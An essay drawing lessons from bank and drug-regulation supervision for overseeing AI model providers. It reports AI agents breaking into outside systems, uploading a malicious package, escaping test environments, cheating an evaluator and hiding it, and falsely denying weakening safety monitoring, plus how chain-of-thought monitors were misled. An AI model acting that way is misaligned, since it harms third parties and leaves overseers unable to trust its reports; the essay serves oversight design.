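The calculation is harder than it looks because the $250,000 insurance limit applies to a customer's combined deposits at each bank within each type of ownership. Suppose a woman has $180,000 in a savings account and $120,000 in a fixed-term deposit, both in her own name. The bank has to recognise that both belong to her, add the balances to get $300,000 and mark $50,000 as uninsured. If she also has a $400,000 joint account with her husband, her half falls under a separate limit and the FDIC insures all of it. A system that treated every account separately would miss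 the $50,000 and wrongly mark $150,000 of the joint account as uninsured.

A bank must test its system, and a senior executive must sign a yearly certification that it works. The FDIC can also run its own tests. The system must be able to block withdrawals from an account until the FDIC has decided how much of it to insure, so that a gap in the records delays a payment rather than causing a wrong one.

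Part 370 works because the FDIC knows which question it will ask. A supervisor of model providers could also choose a few questions that companies must always be ready to answer, such as where every copy of a model's weights is, which agents can reach an outside network, and who can shut them down. Companies would have to answer within a day and prove each year that they could. But this approach wouldn't help with a kind of incident nobody had imagined, which is why banks also need the more general ability that BCBS 239 describes.

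### Sending in an outside expert

If a firm cannot or will not put together an answer, UK financial regulators can have an outsider do it. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them require a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It can approve an expert whom the firm proposes or appoint one itself, and the firm pays either way. The firm's suppliers, including any company that runs its computers, must also help the expert.

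Section 166A applies when a firm has broken a rule to collect certain information and keep it up to date. The regulator can then have a skilled person collect or update that information. In the hotel example, the skilled person might read through loan contracts and company registers to work out which hotels the group owns. This makes poor record-keeping expensive for the firm responsible, and means the regulator doesn't have to keep specialists on staff for every possible problem.

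A consultant may be lenient with a firm that could hire it again. The regulator controls the appointment and the questions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

OpenAI's arrangement with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident was similar in some ways, but OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model, but it does not expressly let an expert reconstruct a company's records at the company's expense. That power would be useful after an incident, when the company's engineers are busy and may have made the mistakes themselves.

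### Conservative defaults

An expert cannot recover a test result that nobody recorded, or answer a question that science has not settled. A supervisor can still apply a conservative default, a rule that assumes the unfavourable answer is true when a firm cannot show otherwise. Some defaults are less strict and only add a margin in the unfavourable direction.

Banks that use their own models to calculate capital have to estimate what share of their borrowers will default. International rules require them to add a margin to the estimate, which must be larger if the data are poor. A simple margin is one standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance. For a default rate p among n borrowers, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If two banks each find that 2 per cent of borrowers defaulted in a year, but one has ten times as much data, its margin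 is about a third as large as the other's.

| | Bank with more data | Bank with less data |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers observed for a year | 2,000 | 200 |
| Defaults | 40 | 4 |
| Observed default rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Margin of one standard error | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Default rate the bank must use | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Expected yearly loss on $100 million of loans, if the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan | $0.92 million | $1.2 million |

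The bank with less data has to assume an extra $280,000 of losses a year, although its borrowers have performed equally well. It can reduce this amount by collecting more data. The formula assumes that borrowers default independently, which is too optimistic in a recession, so a real margin might need to be larger.

US capital rules are stricter for securitisations, which are investments that pay out from a pool of loans. If a bank cannot show its regulator that it thoroughly understands a securitisation, it must multiply the investment's value by 12.5 before calculating the capital it must hold. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, a $10 million investment needs $10 million × 12.5 × 0.08 = $10 million of capital. The bank may keep the investment, but it must hold enough capital to cover losing all of it.

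Drug manufacturers face a similar presumption when they cannot explain a failed test. In the earlier example, a tablet that should contain at least 95 per cent of its labelled dose measured 94. If the laboratory finds no mistake in the weighing, the instrument or the calculations, and several repeat tests then pass, those passes do not cancel the first result. Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer's quality unit should "err on the side of caution" and release the batch only if a full investigation shows that the failure does not reflect the batch's quality. Otherwise, the manufacturer should reject the batch.

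### When an AI tool did not mention the rule

A firm may also lack an answer because it did not know it had to find one. In April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the FDA for the first time criticised a manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties. The company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records.

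Inspectors found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its process, which means proving that the process reliably makes a sound product. Staff said they did not know of the requirement because the AI agent had not told them. The FDA did not accept this excuse and told the company that an authorised person in the quality unit must review and approve anything the AI writes. DLA Piper points out that the agency does not prohibit manufacturers from using AI for this work.

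The company had no record of validating its process because nobody had done the work, so an order to produce documents would have achieved nothing. It needed to validate the process before selling more drugs. Similarly, a model provider that lets its own models summarise logs or choose which alerts staff see should still be responsible if it misses an incident because a model did not flag it.

### The AI Office's first questions

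The AI Office made its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

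Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models, which Virkkunen did not name, received questions about safety and security. She said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

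On security, the Commission asked how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen added in October that the questions cover whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Only a formal decision compels it to answer. Article 91 of the AI Act does not make this distinction. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.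 Euractiv reports that, in practice, the Commission can send a second request before fining a provider that did not answer the first.

A request for information, like a request for access to a model, must state its purpose and set a deadline, though the European Commission's text of Article 91 does not specify the deadline's length. A provider's lawyers may supply the answers, but the provider remains fully responsible for them. By the same logic, it should be responsible for an answer that its own AI model drafted.

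The Commission also wanted information about the summer's hacking incidents. According to a Euronews report that Constantin describes, OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, also reported the demand on 9 October. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later.

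By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, citing the news outlet Rapporteur). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The AI Office may find it hard to check so many replies. In June 2026, Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

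### Sorting questions about AI

Even a fully cooperative company could answer some of the Commission's questions better than others. The table sorts some of these questions, along with others a supervisor might ask, by the most likely obstacle to answering them.

| Question | Likely obstacle | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| What did outside evaluators recommend, and what did the company do? | The company may be withholding the answer | Demand the documents by a set date |
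| How many times did agents get past their restrictions? | The evidence is scattered across many logs | Require a search, and have an expert check it |
| How did an abandoned version of the model perform in testing? | Nobody kept the results | Repeat the test if a copy of the model survives, or else assume an unfavourable result |
| Why did the agent break into another company's computer? | Parts of the question are open | Ask for experiments as well as an explanation |
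| Can the model help a beginner make a biological weapon? | Nobody can reliably prove that the answer is no | Require safeguards as if the answer were yes |

An honest company can still miscount its incidents, as Anthropic did when its first count of its cases of unauthorised access missed one. A supervisor should therefore ask how the company searched and what it might have missed, and expect the number to change.

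Some questions about what a model was trained on are harder to answer than others. A company knows which large collections of data it bought or copied, so if it refuses to list them, it is withholding the answer. The AI Act requires a public summary of training data, but Euractiv reports that many companies had given only sketchy information or none. It is harder to find out whether the data included a particular novel, because staff may have to search trillions of words in many files. A rule like Part 370 could require a company to build an index and be able to run such a search within a set time. If the company deleted some data after training, it may no longer be able to answer at all.

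The reason a model did something is harder to establish. Logs can show which commands an agent ran, and its chain of thought may give a reason, though perhaps not the whole one. Investigators can learn more by running the same version again with one condition changed. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment in 60 of 100 attempts when it is instructed to succeed at any cost, and in 5 of 100 without that instruction. The instruction clearly affects how often the agent breaks out, even if nobody understands what happened inside the model. The company can run this experiment only if it kept the model and its instructions.

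Dangerous abilities are difficult for a different reason. One successful test can show that a model has an ability, but no number of failed tests can completely rule it out. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 about one time in twenty. A thousand failures would lower that limit to about 0.3 per cent. Both figures assume that the testers gave the model the best tools and instructions and that it performed as well as it could, which cannot be checked by running more tests of the same kind.

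### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic applied a conservative default to itself. Its safety policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had this ability, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. So it released the model with the stronger safeguards, including filters for dangerous requests and more protection against theft of the model's weights.

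When uncertain, Anthropic decided from the evidence about each model whether to default to stricter safeguards. It concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not need Level 4 safeguards, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, did not need Level 3.

OpenAI took a similar step two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and applied the corresponding safeguards. It did so without definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm. Anthropic's later 2025 Opus models also had the Level 3 safeguards.

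The uncertainty remained when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The company explained that quick tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but could not prove that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies had given ambiguous results, and more capable models were available by the time they finished. The new policy dropped a promise to pause training if the required safeguards were not ready, and relied more on published risk reports.

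The 2025 decision shows that a company can act on a risk it cannot measure and still sell its product. But Anthropic set its own threshold, judged its own evidence and later changed its own policy, whereas a bank cannot remove the margin from its capital calculation just because it has become inconvenient.

### Do defaults punish honest uncertainty?

Conservative defaults can penalise the most candid companies if the supervisor applies them only to those that admit doubt. Suppose one company tests its model thoroughly and reports that it is unsure about a risk, while another tests very little and declares its model safe. Imposing safeguards only on the first would reward the second for carelessness. The supervisor should instead require both companies to show their evidence. The careless company would have less to show, so the default would apply to it too.

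A default can also give companies a reason to lie. Suppose admitting uncertainty would cost a company $10 million in delays and extra safeguards, and being caught in a lie would cost it $100 million. A company that cared only about money would lie if it thought the chance of being caught was below 10 per cent. If a milder default reduced the cost of admitting uncertainty to $2 million, the company would lie only if it thought the chance was below 2 per cent. Milder defaults therefore encourage honesty, but they may also protect the public less.

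Safeguards also have drawbacks for users. In January 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that an early version of their filters refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run the model by almost 24 per cent. At a million ordinary requests a day, that would be 3,800 extra refusals, some of them to people doing legitimate research. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a risk of mass casualties, but not for every question that a company cannot answer. A default should cover specific, serious risks, and it should be stricter when the unfavourable answer would be worse.

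A supervisor should also distinguish between admitting ignorance and giving an incomplete answer. Article 101 allows fines for incomplete information but does not say how this applies to a provider that honestly does not know. The AI Office could state that it will treat an answer as complete if the provider explains what it does not know, how it tried to find out and what would settle the question. The provider could still be at fault for failing to keep a record that the law required.

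The objection is strongest for open questions. A bank can reduce its margin by collecting more data, but a model provider may have no way to prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so a temporary default could last for years. The supervisor should review such defaults regularly and support research that could replace them.

The AI Act's scientific panel could help when a firm cannot answer the question. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about losses of control and whether people can still monitor new models. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel could use this power to compare unpublished monitoring results from several companies, which no single company could do.

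## How false and missing records are found

A firm can also answer every question on time from records it has falsified. Reading such a record more closely rarely helps, because whoever wrote it wanted it to look ordinary. Examiners have to compare it with something else that should agree with it, such as another company's books.

### Keystone's loans

The First National Bank of Keystone was a small bank in a poor part of rural West Virginia. In the early 1990s it began buying risky home loans from around the country, bundling them and selling the bundles to investors. Its reported assets grew from $107 million in 1992 to $1.1 billion in 1999, but the business was losing money and some of the bank's officers were stealing from the bank. They hid the losses by listing loans that belonged to someone else as the bank's assets.

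Outside companies called servicers collected the borrowers' payments and kept records of who owned each loan. Two of them, Advanta and Compu-Link, handled most of the loans on Keystone's books, so their records could have exposed the fraud at any time. But the OCC's examiners got their information about the servicers through the bank. The trade newspaper American Banker reported that Keystone had allegedly given the examiners doctored data and claimed it came directly from the servicers.

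The examiners already distrusted Keystone's figures. They had found more than $100 million of accounting errors, and in 1998 they concluded that the bank had not filed an accurate Call Report for seven quarters. That May, the OCC made the bank agree to hire a national accounting firm. The bank chose Grant Thornton, which gave the audit the highest possible risk rating.

Grant Thornton did write to the servicers. The OCC's *Notice of Assessment of a Civil Money Penalty*, which sets out its charges against the firm, describes the firm's exchange with one of them, Advanta. Keystone's books showed Advanta servicing $242 million of the bank's loans, but Advanta's written reply listed only $6 million. After a three-minute call from the auditor, an Advanta employee emailed her a record of another $236 million. That brought the total to the expected $242 million, but the email named United National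 Bank as the owner of the $236 million.

The auditor wrote on her copy that the employee had told her these loans really belonged to Keystone. The trial judge later concluded that the employee had never told her this, according to the appeal ruling in *Grant Thornton, LLP v. Federal Deposit Insurance*.

The letter to Compu-Link asked for the balance of "the loans serviced by you", but it should also have asked who owned each loan. Compu-Link replied that the balance was $227 million, more than $200 million of which belonged to United.

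Grant Thornton tested Keystone's interest income mostly against the bank's own figures and approved the accounts in April 1999. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia found in *Grant Thornton, LLP v. Federal Deposit Insurance* (2007) that more than $65 million of the $98.8 million in reported interest income did not exist. The auditors could have tested most of the reported income by comparing about a dozen payment records from servicers with Keystone's bank statement.

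Four months later, examiners visited Advanta and Compu-Link themselves. The Comptroller, Hawke (2000), told Congress that the examiners discovered Keystone did not own $515 million of the loans on its books. This was nearly half of the bank's reported assets. The OCC closed the bank on 1 September 1999.

Keystone had been insolvent since 1996, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Grant Thornton, LLP v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2008), which put the false assets at about $450 million. The fraud therefore hid the insolvency for about three years, despite repeated examinations and a full audit. The court cancelled the OCC's fine against the auditors because auditing a bank is not the same as conducting its business.

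The Treasury's inspector general thought examiners might have relied too heavily on the bank's audited accounts, according to American Banker's *Treasury*. In American Banker's *Comptroller Says Examiners Handled Keystone Properly*, Hawke said armed guards followed the examiners and people searched their trash. This hostility was a good reason to go to servicers such as Advanta sooner, because the bank's guards couldn't control who visited them.

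### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, instead of asking a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash at the time.

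In June 2020 the two Philippine banks said that Wirecard was not their customer and that documents showing otherwise were forgeries. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. German prosecutors date the false accounting to 2015, about five years earlier. Germany's financial regulator had missed it too, and in 2019 had filed a criminal complaint against journalists who were questioning the company's accounts.

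At both Keystone and Wirecard, the people relying on third-party evidence had let the firm or its associates supply it. A supervisor should find the third party's address independently, then send the question and receive the answer directly.

### Who could confirm facts about a model provider

Several outsiders have information about a model provider that an AI supervisor could check. The table lists some of these outsiders and gives reasons to be careful about their answers.

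| Outsider | What it could confirm | Why its answer might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | How many chips the provider used, for how long, and how much data left the data centre | It may not see what ran on the chips, and it may own shares in the provider |
| Chip supplier | How many chips it delivered and when | The provider may also rent chips or buy them through others |
| Electricity company | How much power a data centre used | Power use alone does not show which model was running |
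| Data seller | Which collections the provider bought | It may not know whether the provider trained on them |
| Evaluation contractor | Which tests it ran, when, and the results | It may know only the version name that the provider gave it |
| Customers | When answers changed or the service failed | They see only their own use |
| Owners of computers that an agent entered | What the agent did on their systems | They may not have noticed |

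Ownership is a concern because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A host with a large stake may still answer honestly, but a supervisor should prefer its billing records to a letter from its executives.

An honest outsider can also be unaware of the facts. In July 2026 Anthropic told three organisations that its models had broken into their systems. The two it initially reached had not detected the activity, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). If a supervisor had asked them in June, they would have sincerely reported no incident.

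A supervisor may also need legal power to question a provider's suppliers. Article 91 of the AI Act covers requests to the model's provider, so the AI Office may have to rely on a cloud host to answer voluntarily. A law could require providers to consent in advance to their suppliers answering a supervisor's questions.

### Comparing materials with products

Drug manufacturers compare the number of tablets they made with the amount of ingredients they used, a check called reconciliation. It works because different people record the two numbers. A press operator who wants to hide tablets that failed a test by throwing them away also needs the storeroom to understate how much powder it issued.

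US rules require a similar count of the labels that a plant issued, used and returned, because a stray label could end up on the wrong drug.

A supervisor could do the same with computing power. In an invented example, a provider has a cluster of 10,000 chips for 30 days. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the cluster has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

| Use of the cluster (invented figures) | Chip-hours |
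|---|---|
| Total available | 7,200,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 600,000 |
| Logged training runs | 4,000,000 |
| Logged evaluations and small experiments | 600,000 |
| Answering customers' requests | 1,500,000 |
| Unexplained | 500,000 |

The supervisor can judge whether the unexplained time matters by estimating what someone could have trained with it. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 500,000 chip-hours provide 500,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 7.2 × 10^23 operations. This is about seven times the 10^23 threshold at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose, and about a fourteenth of the 10^25 at which it presumes systemic risk. It would also be enough to do a lot of further training on an existing model.

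The gap might have an innocent cause, such as a run that crashed before it wrote its log. But the supervisor should not accept a gap just because it is within the normal accuracy of the meters. Even a 2 per cent allowance would be 144,000 chip-hours here, enough for 2 × 10^23 operations. Comparing several months helps because measurement errors should sometimes make the logged hours exceed the total, whereas hidden runs would always leave hours unexplained.

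The total should come from the cloud host or from meters that the provider cannot adjust. A dishonest provider could still disguise a training run as work for customers. The supervisor could check this against customers' bills, because 1.5 million chip-hours of answers should have produced a corresponding amount of billed text. The provider could also use a cluster that the supervisor doesn't know about, which chip suppliers' delivery records would help reveal.

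This method would not find a suppressed evaluation, because a test with 1,000 prompts uses so little computing power that leaving it out would not change the rounded figures.

### Torn papers at Intas

On 22 November 2022, FDA inspectors arrived at a plant in Gujarat, India, where Intas Pharmaceuticals made drugs for the US market. According to the FDA (2022), a laboratory officer heard that they were walking towards the room with the balances. He tore up printouts from a balance and another instrument, threw them into a bin and poured acid over them. He later told the inspectors that he was trying to destroy evidence of tests that had gone badly.

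At an Intas drug plant, an inspector found a bag hidden under a staircase. It held wet papers and smelled strongly of chemicals. A manager said someone had spilled acid and wiped it up with tissues, and this explanation delayed the inspectors in finding out what had happened. Another inspector found a truck about 150 metres from the plant, waiting for clearance to leave the industrial zone. It was full of plastic bags, many containing shredded or torn records. The inspectors questioned the driver and had Intas employees help them fit some of the pieces together.

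Some fragments from the plant's scrap came from an unofficial list of alarms in the production area. It mentioned high humidity, low air pressure and "unofficial cleaning". The official monitoring system's audit trail for the same two days contained none of these comments. Staff had classified every alarm as non-critical and gave "cleaning activity" as the reason for most of them. The audit trail might have been working correctly, but staff had entered harmless explanations in it, and the inspectors needed the torn list to discover this.

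A model provider's discarded material would mostly be digital. Staff might delete chat messages or a copy of a model, but a backup could still contain the messages, and a cloud host's storage bill could show that the copy had existed. In the Hugging Face incident, the files that agents had left on OpenAI's own software service were digital evidence of this kind. A supervisor could require a company to suspend automatic deletion as soon as an investigation begins.

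### A test repeated until it passed

The torn printouts also showed that a laboratory officer at the Gujarat plant had weighed out samples of the same batch several times in about 45 minutes and tested them. The times on the printouts did not match the official log of instrument use. In the warning letter that followed, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), the FDA wrote that an analyst had admitted he did not report all the results. The testing instrument could have saved its data electronically, but the laboratory did not use this feature, so throwing away a printout destroyed the only official record of a test.

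Another instrument numbered its printouts automatically, so inspectors could tell that some were missing. They could also check results from chromatographs, because those files still existed. Analysts had entered settings by hand that made impurity peaks look smaller, and reviewers had looked only at the final version. When the laboratory reprocessed some of the data consistently during the inspection, at least one result changed from a pass to a failure.

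The company had done something similar with whole batches. It made a fourth batch of an injection to help prove that its manufacturing process worked, but this batch contained too much of an impurity. It then made a fifth batch and included that in its report without mentioning that the fourth had failed. An AI company that reported only the last of several evaluations would be doing much the same thing, even if the published result was genuine.

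Between January 2020 and the inspection almost three years later, the laboratories aborted hundreds of chromatograph runs. Over the same period, the plant reported no samples from its cleanest areas with microbes above the limit at which it had to act, which should have made the quality department suspicious. When inspectors counted the colonies on some plates themselves, they found more than the analysts had recorded.

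Intas had missed several chances to catch this. A 2018 review had found weak audit trails in its manufacturing equipment. The company had logged five cases of missing documents since August 2020, blamed each on staff error and taken no corrective action in four of them. On the day of the acid incident, an assistant manager reported the destroyed records to a senior manager, but the company waited six days to open an investigation.

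In May 2023 FDA inspectors found that workers at a second Intas plant had revised reports after machines counted particles in vials, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Finds Poor Data Integrity At Second Intas Plant*. The FDA said staff had been altering defect counts since 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again warns drug facility where workers poured acid on quality data*. In March 2026 the FDA (2026) warned Intas again, this time for failing to investigate discrepancies thoroughly.

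### Copied heart traces

A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually has to show that the drug delivers the same amount of medicine into the blood as the original. The company often pays a contractor to test both drugs on volunteers. GVK Biosciences ran such trials in Hyderabad, India. To check the volunteers' health, it recorded electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity.

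In 2014 French inspectors compared heart traces from different volunteers and concluded that staff at GVK had used one person's trace for several people. The European Medicines Agency said this had gone on for at least five years. GVK disputed the finding. Regulators had visited the site during those years without catching the copies. A copied trace shows a real, healthy heart, so a reviewer who reads one volunteer's file at a time has no reason to question it.

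The traces were not needed to show that the drugs were equivalent. But European regulators no longer trusted the site's other data and recommended suspending about 700 products that depended on it.

The FDA now has software for this kind of comparison, including a tool called DABERS for finding pairs of volunteers whose blood measurements are suspiciously alike. In 2021 the agency rejected studies from two other Indian contractors, Panexcell and Synchron, after it found implausible similarities between volunteers' data.

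One match does not prove fraud, because the software compares every volunteer with every other, and some pairs may look alike by chance. A trial with 40 volunteers has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If the data from two unrelated people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking like copies, about half of trials this size will produce at least one such pair without any fraud. Inspectors can use the matches to decide which volunteers' original samples to examine.

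The same approach could expose invented AI test scores, because real ones vary. Suppose a model can answer half the questions in a very large collection, and the company reports ten tests of 100 questions, drawn afresh each time. Scores would typically stray from 50 by about 5 points (the standard deviation, or the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5). A real score has about a 24 per cent chance of being 49, 50 or 51. All ten scores would fall in that range in only about one in 2 million such sets of tests, so a supervisor who saw this should ask for the transcripts. Steady scores would be less surprising if the company used the same 100 questions every time, since the model might keep getting the same ones right.

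### The employee who went to the FDA

Dinesh Thakur joined the Indian drug company Ranbaxy in 2003. The following year his manager asked him to check the data behind its products, after inspectors for the World Health Organization had found problems at one of its contractors. Thakur's team compared, market by market, what the company had told regulators about its products with the data it held. They found that staff had invented some results and had no data for others. His manager took the findings to a committee of the board. Thakur left in 2005, and that August he began writing to the FDA under an assumed name.

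Some of the false records concerned shelf life. A company is supposed to keep samples at a set temperature and test them after, say, three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy had run some tests meant for different months on the same day or within a few days of each other. It had also kept some samples in a refrigerator, where drugs usually break down more slowly. An FDA reviewer who saw only the application would have found the results and dates believable.

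An insider could tell the FDA which products to examine and where the original data were, but the agency still had to prove the case. Inspectors visited one Ranbaxy plant in February 2006, but the FDA did not block imports of about 30 of the company's drugs until September 2008. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013. The US government's civil case covered false data affecting drugs sold from 2003 to 2010, including several years after Thakur's first message.

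Thakur received more than $48 million under a US law that rewards people who expose false claims for government money. The law applied because public health programmes had paid for the drugs. An engineer who reports a hidden AI test may get no such reward unless the government bought the model. AI staff may also have a lot to lose, since much of their pay is often in company shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees in its exit documents with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

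The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models, according to Mätzler. These channels could reveal what no log contains, such as an instruction given in a meeting. A tip may be mistaken or malicious, so the office would need to check it against records, as the FDA did. It should ask the company for a wide set of documents, because a request for a specific file might reveal who sent the tip.

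### How many transcripts someone has to read

A supervisor without a tip might choose records at random. Random selection works well for common problems but can easily miss rare ones. The three incidents that Anthropic found in its July 2026 review involved only six of 141,006 evaluation runs. A fourth incident was in transcripts that the review had left out.

To simplify the calculation, suppose that all four incidents were among 141,000 transcripts and that each took up only one. If an examiner reads n transcripts at random, the chance of leaving out any particular one is 1 − n/141,000. The chance of leaving out all four is very close to that number multiplied by itself four times:

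P(at least one incident) = 1 − (1 − n/141,000)^4

With a sample of 1,000, the chance is 1 − 0.9929^4, or about 3 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the examiner needs a sample size n for which (1 − n/141,000)^4 equals 0.05. The fourth root of 0.05 is 0.473, so the examiner has to read 52.7 per cent of the transcripts, or about 74,000.

Even this sample would probably not include every incident. The last column of the table gives the chance of including all four, which is roughly (n/141,000)^4.

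| Transcripts read | Chance of including at least one incident | Chance of including all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | Almost none |
| 10,000 | 25% | Almost none |
| 74,000 | 95% | 8% |
| 139,200 | Almost certain | 95% |

A full search is necessary when a single case would be serious, such cases are rare, and nobody knows where to look. A sample is enough to estimate how often something common happens. If a safeguard fails in one transcript in 100, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten failures.

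A full search is possible without a person reading everything. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring, but a search can miss an incident in the transcripts it covers. If a reader, human or AI, recognises 90 per cent of serious incidents, the chance of recognising all four is 0.9^4, or 66 per cent. A supervisor could measure the reader's recognition rate by secretly adding transcripts of known incidents and counting how many the reader finds. The supervisor also needs a complete list of the transcripts to search, since Anthropic's first review could not have found an incident in transcripts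 it did not include.

### When the agent gives the false account

An AI agent can also give a false account of what it did. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had wrongly denied weakening the company's safety monitoring. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that agents in the Hugging Face incident had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. This first explanation relied partly on what the models had written. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated while it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software registry.

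Anthropic later tested this explanation by restarting the model from points in the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide evidence of its actions.

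When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on the old transcripts, the monitors that read the chain of thought were also misled. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning indicated that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that checked network connections against a list of permitted addresses would not have depended on that reasoning.

A supervisor can still question an agent, or ask the company to do so, because the answers may suggest where to look. The supervisor should check those answers against records the agent could not have written or changed, just as a bank examiner would check a loan officer's explanation of a missing repayment.

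## Surprise visits and checking that the thing tested is the thing in use

A firm can lead a supervisor to think it normally behaves better than it does without falsifying any records. It can clean the plant for the week of the visit, or give the examiner a version of its product that customers never receive.

### Lehman's quarter-ends

Investment banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. A bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to take them back a few days later, when it repays the cash with interest. Because the securities are coming back, the bank normally keeps them on its balance sheet and records the cash as a debt.

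Lehman Brothers used a variant it called Repo 105. It handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, and this unusually large margin let it book the exchange as a sale, so the securities left its balance sheet and no debt appeared. Lehman then used the cash to pay off other debts before the quarter ended. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed money, repaid the cash and put the securities back on its books. *Report of Examiner Anton R. Valukas*, the investigation of Lehman's collapse for the bankruptcy court, found that the securities were usually gone for seven to ten days.

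Lehman moved $38.6 billion in this way at the end of its 2007 financial year, $49.1 billion a quarter later and $50.38 billion the quarter after that. Investors were pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage, the ratio of assets to owners' capital. A hypothetical firm with $400 billion of assets and $25 billion of capital has a ratio of 16. If it moves $50 billion of securities off its books and pays down debt, the ratio falls to 14, even though it must take the securities back the following week.

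The transactions were real, and Valukas did not decide whether booking them as sales broke the accounting standard. But he found the published accounts misleading, partly because Lehman told investors in them that it treated all its repos as borrowing. Lehman's supervisors did not know about Repo 105. Its auditor, Ernst & Young (now EY), knew of the accounting policy but said it did not have to look at how much, or when, Lehman used Repo 105. The auditor held that Lehman's motive did not matter if the accounting was correct, according to Valukas (2011) in *The Role of the Accounting Profession in Preventing Another Financial Crisis*.

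A daily average makes this much less rewarding. If the firm in the example holds $400 billion for 80 days of a quarter and $350 billion for the last ten, its average is $394 billion and its ratio is 15.8. To report 14, it would have to keep the $50 billion off its books all quarter. That would be expensive with transactions like Lehman's, which cost more than ordinary repos. US regulators now use a daily average of balance-sheet assets over the quarter to calculate one leverage ratio for the largest banks.

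### Year-end dips at the largest banks

Supervisors require extra capital from banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. They score each bank on measures such as its size and its links to other banks. SUERF's *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* explains that banks report only year-end figures for these measures, and that the scores fall into wide bands. Moving up a band raises the capital a bank must hold by between 0.5 and 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counting for more). A bank with $1 trillion of these assets could therefore reduce its capital requirement by at least $5 billion by shrinking slightly for a few days in December.

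Pliszka and Schlam found in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* that the largest banks cut the relevant exposures at year-end by roughly twice as much as other banks, then reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest among banks that were close to a threshold or already had high capital surcharges.

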